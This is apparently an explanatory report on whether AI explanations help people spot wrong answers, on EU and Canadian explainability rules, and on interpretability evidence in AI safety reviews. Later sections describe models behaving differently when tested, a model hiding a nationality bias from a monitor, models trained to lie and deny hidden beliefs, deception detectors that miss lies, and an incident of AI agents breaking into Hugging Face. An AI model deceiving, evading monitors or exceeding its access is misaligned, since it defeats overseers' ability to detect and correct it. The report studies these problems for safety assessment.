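The best version depends on how accurate the AI is. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had agreed with it at the same rates, those with explanations would have been correct 72% of the time and those with sources 69%. Explanations would then have looked like the better choice, even though they led people to accept more wrong answers.

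Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it didn't. Kim and colleagues had not planned the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

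Explanations can also affect how sure people are. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in language models' answers with the models' own confidence. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers that someone is 70% sure of are right. The models' confidence was much better calibrated than that of people who read the models' standard explanations. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

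*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) also reports that in this work, which involved 301 participants, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. This fits the finding by Weisberg and colleagues that people rate longer explanations of psychology more highly.

More persuasive wording seems to matter less than having an explanation at all. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. They saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

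Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions (p = .44). People followed the AI's predictions more often with the neutral explanation than with none, and they tended to do the same with the persuasive version, though less strongly. With the extremely persuasive version, the increase tapered off, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. People took longest to decide with this version, even though timing began only after the whole explanation had appeared.

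In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased people's acceptance of the AI's wrong predictions at least as much as their acceptance of its right ones. This may explain why following the AI more often did not make people more accurate. The increase occurred even though people learned after every decision whether they had been correct, which should have helped them notice the AI's mistakes.

### A study of full reasoning and two-sided arguments

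Some language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether reading this text helps people spot wrong answers. The participants were high school graduates, who worked on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. They knew enough to follow an explanation but generally couldn't solve the problems.

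Each person judged the answers to eight problems, of which four were right and four were wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five versions:

- the answer alone;
- the answer with the full reasoning of the model that produced it, DeepSeek R1;
- the answer with a summary of that reasoning;
- the answer with an explanation, written afterwards by another model, of why it was right;
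- the answer with arguments both for and against it.

The paper reports recall, which here means the share of right answers that people accepted, and precision, the share of accepted answers that were right. Because people saw equal numbers of right and wrong answers, these two figures determine how often they accepted wrong ones:

$$\text{wrong answers accepted}=\text{recall}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

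For the answer alone, this gives 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533, or 53.4%. Another table in the paper lists these rates directly, with slightly different values.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted, calculated | Wrong answers accepted, as listed | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 76.0% | 55.3% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
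| Summary of reasoning | 64.6% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.5% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The calculated rates fit the paper's figures for correct judgements better. But the two sets of rates differ on whether people who read the full reasoning accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. The difference is 2 points in one set and 0.2 points in the opposite direction in the other, so the study found no clear effect on overreliance.

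The abstract makes a stronger claim, which the table doesn't support. It describes reasoning traces and one-sided explanations as persuasive but uninformative, and says that only two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the table, people who read the full reasoning made just as many correct judgements as those who read both sides. Both groups accepted right answers at a rate 21 percentage points higher than wrong ones, compared with about 8 points for people who saw only the answer. The full reasoning helped people recognise right answers, while the two-sided arguments helped a little with both right and wrong answers.

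Palod and colleagues also define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By that definition, false trust was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw only the answer, and every kind of explanation lowered it. Yet they write in the introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone.

The study is also too small to settle most of these questions. Each figure for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 points. The largest difference in the table for wrong answers, between one-sided and two-sided arguments, is under 12 points. The researchers would have needed almost 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point increase in overreliance.

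In a simple test that treats every judgement as independent, only two differences from the answer-alone group are significant. People accepted more right answers after reading the full reasoning or the one-sided argument. These differences might not remain significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

Again, people's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how useful they were. People most often found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (83% of cases), although a different model had written it afterwards. They found the full reasoning helpful least often (56.5%). When people called the full reasoning helpful, they had accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they had accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. But they rated the reasoning after judging the answer, so some may have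 called it helpful because they had accepted the answer.

### When checking is cheap

One theory of overreliance is that people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested this by varying task difficulty, how easy the explanation was to understand and how much people could earn. On harder tasks, explanations reduced overreliance compared with showing only the AI's prediction. Overreliance increased when explanations were harder to understand and decreased when people could earn a bonus for correct answers.

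An arithmetic problem shows why an explanation might help most with a hard task. Few people could quickly say whether 8,051 is a prime number. If an AI says it isn't, because 83 × 97 = 8,051, anyone with a calculator can confirm this in seconds. The explanation makes checking the answer much faster than solving the problem. For 15, an explanation would save almost no time, because people can see at once that it is 3 × 5.

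Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either does alone. According to Pafla and colleagues' summary of Fok and Weld's argument, knowing which inputs mattered usually doesn't let people verify a recommendation. For example, knowing that a loan model relied mainly on income doesn't tell a bank whether a particular borrower will repay.

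The theory also explains why a bonus for correct judgements doesn't always stop people from accepting wrong answers. Palod and colleagues paid such a bonus, but their participants couldn't check an engineering problem however hard they tried. Someone who reads a long account of a circuit without access to the model is in much the same position.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Researchers can also make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Psychologists call such methods cognitive forcing because they push people to think instead of accepting the first suggestion. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and two colleagues, three such methods reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people liked them less, according to *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025). The review by Raees and Papangelis also lists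 cognitive forcing and getting a second opinion among the measures that helped, but found no effect for explanations based on examples or on the importance of inputs.

People who answer before seeing an AI's suggestion still often switch to a wrong one. Spillner and colleagues analysed 283 people who each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. When the suggestion differed from their answer, they switched to it 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the AI's 73%.

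Many participants hardly read the explanations. In one round, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside an explanation, and 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention test missed it. The AI agreed with everyone's first choice on that item, so people had little reason to read on. Across the study, they spent about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

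Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion may help when the person and the AI disagree, but when both make the same mistake, the AI's agreement gives the person a reason to stop checking. Answering first could also make people rely too little on the AI, because those who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it. The analysis left out participants who saw the AI's suggestion immediately, so it can't show how much answering first changed overreliance or underreliance.

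Experience with AI seemed to make people more sceptical. Written explanations led people without it to switch almost as often when the AI was wrong (73% of cases) as when it was right (77%). People with experience switched in 37% of cases when the AI was wrong and 51% when it was right. The subgroups were small, and the researchers did not test the differences between them.

### Reading the evidence

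Sources reduced overreliance in the study by Kim and colleagues, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When people clicked, they spent 2.1 minutes on the question instead of 1.1. When Theta was wrong, they answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they didn't. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the links might account for only part of the difference. The researchers had found that the sources were real and tended to be accurate, which users can't take for granted.

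People read much more of the evidence when it is already on the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the AI had got wrong. Each verdict appeared next to two documents the AI had used, which people could open with a click. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

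Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. The rest saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
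| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations made people less likely to read all the evidence, but had no significant effect on how often they used the AI's verdicts. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people can see the evidence.

That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the study can't show how much it helped. People also chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, instead of saying whether the claim was true. Choosing more research had no downside for them, which may have made them more cautious. In real work it would take time, and people already spent an average of 30 minutes on eight claims and a questionnaire.

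Evidence can also persuade people for poor reasons. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the documents' sources, and some participants tried to judge reliability from style and format instead. They often looked for statistics, and some treated numbers as a sign of credibility even though they couldn't know where the numbers came from.

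## What interpretability evidence do auditors and regulators ask for today?

Regulators mostly ask for explanations that people can understand, and none of the rules described below requires proof that an explanation is faithful. AI developers have included interpretability evidence in their safety reports anyway, but outside reviewers have mostly had to judge it from written accounts.

### Two articles of the EU AI Act

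The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Two of its articles deal with explanations, and both concern high-risk systems, a legal category that includes software for scoring loan applicants or sorting job applications. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is the "provider" and the organisation that uses it is the "deployer".

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 13* sets out the provider's obligations to the deployer. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with instructions they can understand. The instructions must always state the system's accuracy and, where applicable, describe what the system can do to help explain its output.

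That accuracy figure covers the system's answers, not its explanations. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system that lists the three facts that counted most in each score. The provider has to report how accurate the scores are, but the article sets no test of whether the system relied on those three facts. A provider that described the system wrongly might well break the rule, since the instructions must be "correct", but the article provides no way to detect the error.

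The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives people the right to ask the deployer of a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision based on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank could perhaps comply by telling a refused applicant that the system's score decided the matter and that two missed payments lowered it, without describing anything inside the model.

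An empty explanation, like the placebos in the diet app experiment, would hardly count as meaningful. A plausible but wrong explanation is a bigger problem, because the applicant can't check it and the bank may not be able to either. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the right may have limited practical effect anyway, because it covers only high-risk systems and EU data protection law already contains a similar right.

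In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the duties on high-risk systems. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. According to an unofficial online edition of the Act, Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that come under EU product safety laws.

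The date for Article 86 is less clear. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The unofficial edition gives 2 August 2026 for *Article 86*, though that entry may predate the amendment. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part, however, so people may not be able to make much use of the right before December 2027.

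### General-purpose models and Canadian banks

The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as the models behind Claude and ChatGPT. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help developers meet these duties. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should assess severe risks and report the results to the Commission's AI Office. Its examples of suitable tests include question sets, adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. The code doesn't require a mechanistic explanation.

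Banks have worked under model-risk rules for longer, and these rules come closer to requiring an explanation of how a model works. Canada's banking and insurance regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), issued *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers any model with more than negligible risk, from a simple statistical formula to a neural network.

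OSFI's *Guideline E-23* tells institutions to set explainability requirements, which may vary with a model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. People who didn't develop the model then review it, which may include "evaluating the level of explainability for the model workings" and confirming that the outputs are "appropriately explainable". OSFI added to its guidance on explainability after the industry asked for more, according to its letter on the guideline.

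An independent reviewer who must question a model's soundness is well placed to test an explanation. But the guideline doesn't say what makes an explanation appropriate, so a reviewer could satisfy it by finding the explanation clear and sensible. The guideline also allows an institution to approve a model with known weaknesses if the institution has other safeguards, and it mentions alternative controls for "black box" models. A bank could therefore use a model that nobody can explain, provided the bank limits the damage the model could do.

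| Rule | Understandable explanation? | Proof of faithfulness? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Yes, for the deployer | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for the affected person | No | August 2026, but with little practical effect before December 2027 if the classification rules must apply first |
| EU code for general-purpose models | No | No | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
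| Canada, Guideline E-23 | Yes, to a degree that depends on the use | No | May 2027 |

### What Anthropic examined inside Claude

The clearest examples of interpretability in a safety assessment come from Anthropic, so they are weak evidence of what other developers do. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a system card, a long document on the model's abilities and risks. The company writes in the card that it "experimented with interpretability methods" as part of its alignment assessment, the search for signs that a model has harmful aims of its own. The methods included SAE features and activation oracles, two of the tools that gave mixed results in AuditBench. They also included attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to an output.

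One experiment concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests would pass them and could still do harm after release. The researchers identified and inhibited internal activity associated with this awareness, then reran their automated behaviour tests. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, particularly going along with harmful instructions and misuse, while other tests showed limited effects, according to the result Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

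An intervention like this is better evidence than a list of activating texts, but its result is harder to interpret. Anthropic gives two possible readings. One is that Opus 4.6 may be more willing to assist with misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest. The other is that checking whether it is being tested is part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use and the ordinary test results would be a fair guide. Mowshowitz says it shouldn't be very difficult to test which is right.

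The label "evaluation awareness" may also be inaccurate, because the activity the researchers inhibited could have had more to do with talking about tests than with recognising them. According to Mowshowitz, the intervention made the model mention being tested less often but had little effect on awareness that it didn't put into words.

Anthropic released the model even though the experiment's result was mildly unfavourable to it.

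### From an experiment to a safety claim

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 covers the risk that the model acts on its own in ways that lead to a catastrophe, for instance by tampering with safety research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the report and rated its main claims. Two of these claims matter most for interpretability.

1. The alignment assessment found no evidence that the model has dangerous, coherent goals of its own.
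2. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from an assessment of this kind.

Interpretability supports the first claim alongside simulated scenarios, monitoring of the model in use, and external testing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the claim and finds the reasoning sufficient, but that rating covers the claim as a whole, not the interpretability work specifically. The claim is also modest, since a search that couldn't have found anything would support it equally well.

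The second claim is about whether the search could have found something. METR was "uncertain" about this and saw significant problems with the reasoning. It expected that models could recognise artificial test scenarios, and it objected that the report relied on such scenarios without analysing evaluation awareness in depth. Anthropic's experiment with inhibited activity addressed this problem but evidently didn't settle it for METR. The contents list of another Anthropic risk report, built around the same claims, includes "exploratory interpretability" investigations under the second claim.

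METR also pointed out that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how much or what kind of misaligned behaviour would count against the first claim. Without such a limit, a company can describe almost any result as compatible with a safe model.

METR's judgement could not have affected the original release. METR reviewed a version of the report that it received on 3 March, and wrote that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been public for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic (2025) wrote an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4, as a pilot. The company had decided that the model was below the capability threshold at which its policy would make the report matter, so it described the report as "not currently load-bearing".

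### What METR has been able to see

For the March review, METR had the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It also used public material and its own tests of the model's capabilities. Its list of evidence doesn't include the model's activations or a repeat of any interpretability experiment. METR could examine how Anthropic reasoned from its interpretability results, but had to trust the results themselves.

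METR's access varied a good deal over the rest of 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. Like a model's other explanations of itself, this text can be useful even if it isn't faithful.

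Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less material for their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

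Anthropic changed the terms in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, whose results METR will publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

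The first results show how much that power can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In March, by contrast, METR had found that redacted information had little influence on its conclusions. The assessors now see more, but outside readers still can't check much of it. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

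### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements the company signed with four organisations in November. The organisations differ in their work and their access.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and versions saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring records, some staff |
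| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | The models' internals, through Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Outputs sampled from saved versions, transcripts, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts |

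Only Goodfire's task is defined as interpretability. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire will also publish some findings, but helping a company debug its training is a different job from checking the company's claims for the public.

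The other three also have limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask the team to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. The team can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the team may say so publicly.

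Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the pilot's limits. The pilot lasts six weeks, and Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce may request more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI declines. It will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

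Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say this falls well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that talking to employees helps assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

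### Could any of them repeat an interpretability result?

To repeat an interpretability experiment, an assessor needs to read the model's activations and usually to change them while the model runs. Goodfire can clearly read them, since its task is to analyse model internals. METR's team at Anthropic may be able to do both, because Anthropic's own researchers work with internals and the team has access similar to a staff member's.

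The published terms don't make clear whether the other organisations could repeat a developer's interpretability results. Apollo Research will have models, saved versions and computing power for independent tests, which would be enough if the access includes activations. Transluce may use some of its own tools on the available models. METR's agreement with OpenAI mentions sampling from saved versions, which means having them produce output. None of these organisations appears to have published a repeat of an interpretability result from a developer's safety report, but most of the arrangements are only weeks old, so this could soon change.

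Involving assessors earlier in development could help as much as giving them deeper access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release. Assessors who start that late have little time to repeat experiments. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' report that assessors need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

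### Auditors as raters

No published experiment appears to have tested how auditors, regulators or compliance staff judge mechanistic explanations, including some known to be wrong. The 54 people who rated animal classifiers for Adebayo and colleagues were only playing the role of quality testers. It is therefore unknown how often a professional auditor would approve a false explanation of a circuit.

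METR's March review is the nearest substitute because it records how professional assessors rated a real safety case. They gave separate ratings for whether the evidence was clearly explained, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether they agreed with it. The review covers 15 claims, including the two above.

| What METR rated | Result |
|---|---|
| Information | Sufficient for all 14 claims that received this rating |
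| Reasoning | Significant issues with 7 of 15 claims |
| Agreement | Agreed with 10, mostly agreed with 4, uncertain about 1 |

METR fully or mostly agreed with six of the seven claims whose reasoning it had criticised. These ratings aren't necessarily mistaken, because METR defines a significant issue as one that creates real uncertainty about a claim without changing the report's main conclusion, and the assessors had evidence of their own. But nobody knows the right answers, so we can't tell from the ratings how accurate the assessors were.

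The review shows what METR learned by asking questions. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for incentives that might teach a model to seek power, and it told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them. People had then looked through those tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the others. Based on this and other details, METR downgraded an issue from significant to minor.

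Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. In another answer, it then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments.

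## What interpretability evidence should count in a deployment decision?

The weight given to an interpretability result should depend on the method's error rates. When a company uses the result to argue that a model is safe, the most important rate is how often the method misses an unsafe model. Nobody has yet established that rate for deception.

Suppose a company wants to release a language model, and its researchers have found an SAE feature labelled "deception". The feature stayed inactive throughout the safety tests, so the company says that the model doesn't deceive people and is safe to release. Not deceiving people wouldn't make the model safe, because it could do harm in other ways. But even if deception is the only risk still in question, an assessor has to decide how much the inactive feature should reassure them.

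### What an inactive feature is worth

The numbers in this calculation are invented too. Before hearing about the feature, the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the model deceives (the prior, *π*). The false-alarm rate *f* is the share of honest models on which the feature would become active, here 1%. The miss rate *m* is the share of deceptive models on which it would stay inactive. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model deceives despite the inactive feature is

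$$P(\text{deceives}\mid\text{inactive})=\frac{\pi m}{\pi m+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

If the feature misses 40% of deceptive models, this is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.891), or about 4%.

| Deceptive models the feature misses | Chance that the model deceives, given an inactive feature |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 2.2% |
| 40% | 4.3% |
| 70% | 7.3% |
| 99% | 10% |

In the last row, the feature is active on deceptive models as rarely as on honest ones, so the assessor learns nothing.

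If nobody knows the miss rate, the answer could be anything from zero to about 10%. The assessor could guess that the feature misses half of deceptive models, which gives 5%, but the reassurance would then come from the guess rather than the test.

If the company has promised to release the model only when the chance of deception is below 1%, the same formula requires a miss rate under 9%. To show that with 95% confidence, the company would need to test the feature on at least 32 deceptive models without a miss, and those models would have to resemble the one it wants to release. The false-alarm rate hardly matters here, since raising it from 1% to 10% changes the 4.3% in the table to only 4.7%.

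### Measuring the miss rate

The assessor should first check the label's precision and recall on held-out cases, which are cases with known answers that weren't used to find or label the feature. Papers on lie detection swap these two terms because they treat the feature as a prediction of deception, rather than the label as a prediction of the feature. The share of lies caught, which those papers call recall, matters most here.

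*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is the closest real test of the company's claim. The researchers gave 38 language models a made-up transcript of a party game in which the model was the secret leader of one team and the other players demanded to know its side. Every model lied at least once. On a Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" mostly stayed inactive during the lies. Of the features the researchers expected to respond, only one, about secrecy in interactions, did so reliably. They also turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B, but none of these changes stopped the lying, although the same procedure did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

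An assessor who had relied on those labels would have passed a model that was lying. The study is preliminary, with 2 to 30 trials per model. DeLeeuw and colleagues got a better result when they ignored the labels and compared all the feature activations at once. In a simulated stock-trading task, the activations separated prompts on which the model made an illegal trade from prompts on which it refused. But the features that differed most were about trading and securities regulation, so they may have reflected the subject of the text more than dishonesty.

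The share of lies caught also depends heavily on the kind of lie. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. The table shows results for their simplest probe on one model. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows results for a separate probe trained on examples of the same kind of lie, after a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive.

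| What the model lied about | Lies caught | AUROC | AUROC after learning from the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, after an instruction to convince the user of something false | 99% | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a question on a hazardous subject | 76% | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knew the user's gender | 10% | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knew how to do a hazardous task | 0% | 0.13 | 0.95 |

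A company that tested only the first kind of lie would report a miss rate of 1%. The second row shows that quoting the lies caught without the false alarms can mislead, because a probe with an AUROC of 0.31 tends to score honest answers higher than lies. The last column suggests that the activations contained the information even where the first probe found nothing. Replacing the raw activations with SAE features made little difference.

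These rates are for single responses, but the company's claim is about a whole model. If a deceptive model lies 20 times in testing and the feature misses each lie independently with a probability of 40%, the chance that it misses all 20 is about one in 90 million. But the table suggests that whether the feature misses a lie depends on the kind of lie. If the model tells only a kind that the feature misses, the feature could miss every one, and a longer test wouldn't help much. False alarms also add up. If they occur independently in 1% of responses, 18% of honest models would set off the feature at least once in 20 responses.

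### Are the known cases really deceptive?

A good score on known cases is informative only if those cases are labelled correctly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

In one example, a model summarised loan applications. Its training data rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have picked up a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly. Whether a deception detector should respond depends on which is true, and we can't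 tell which from the summaries alone.

Smith and colleagues raise a similar doubt about role-play, and it applies to the party game. A model that claims to be on the other team may just be playing the part it was given. In that case, an inactive deception feature is not an error, and DeLeeuw and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about real deception than it seems.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to build cases without this problem. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour or belief and to deny it when asked. They checked for the belief in the reasoning the models write before answering. One model had learned to treat every user as female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine form *allée*. When the user asked whether it knew their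 gender, it reasoned that it did but should deny it, and then did so.

The researchers tested four lie detectors. Three used the model's activations or the probabilities it gives to possible answers. On ordinary models instructed to lie, these three had a median balanced accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognized as honest, so guessing gives 0.5. On the models trained to lie, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only beliefs that appear in that reasoning.

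A balanced accuracy of 0.65 with a 1% false-alarm rate would mean catching 31% of lies. If the detector also caught 31% of deceptive models, then not flagging a model would lower the assessor's probability that it is deceptive only from 10% to about 7%.

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that testing lie detectors involves a circularity that better engineering may not remove. To prove that a test model is lying, someone has to show what it really believes, which is already a form of lie detection. So every test case is one that some method can already detect. The miss rate could be much higher on models whose lies no existing method can detect.

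Some of the evidence is positive. *Did you lie?* also found that, across 31 models of very different sizes, all four detectors tended to work better on instructed lies when the model was more capable. *Telling FIBS* (2026) concludes that probes effectively detect sabotage and also catch deception that a model doesn't put into words. But part of its test data comes from models that followed instructions to deceive, or that had learned to answer wrongly after a trigger such as a formal greeting. Smith and colleagues would hesitate to call such cases strategic.

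### Baselines, conditions of use and a rerun

A feature can score well by chance when someone picks it out of thousands. If an SAE has 16,384 features and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing a screening test by luck, about 16 will pass even if none has anything to do with deception. The company should repeat its search on a null baseline, such as the same responses with the labels "honest" and "deceptive" shuffled, and report how well the best feature scores there.

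The test cases also have to cover the conditions of use. If the company tested a feature on short questions in English but will sell the model as an agent that works for hours with access to email, the feature's miss rate is unknown for most of what the model will do. Evaluation awareness is a harder problem, because if the model deceived only outside tests, even a perfect detector would stay inactive during testing.

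Finally, someone else should rerun the measurement. In a 2025 study, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the study and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the probe's threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. If the assessor used these figures as rates for whole models, the chance that a model with a negative result is deceptive would rise from 0.4% to 2.9%.

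A rerun may need less access than companies fear. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits that varied in access to a model's internals, number of queries and probe size. For lie detection on four large language models, access to a first hidden layer was crucial, and deeper access added little. On kinds of lies the probe hadn't been trained on, more access didn't always help, but a larger probe did. They had thousands of labelled lies, which an assessor of a new model wouldn't have.

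Actual access can be much narrower than in those simulations. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved.

### Can a causal test mislead?

The company might answer that it patched the feature's direction while the model was lying, and the model then told the truth. That is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't prove that the model normally uses this direction to lie.

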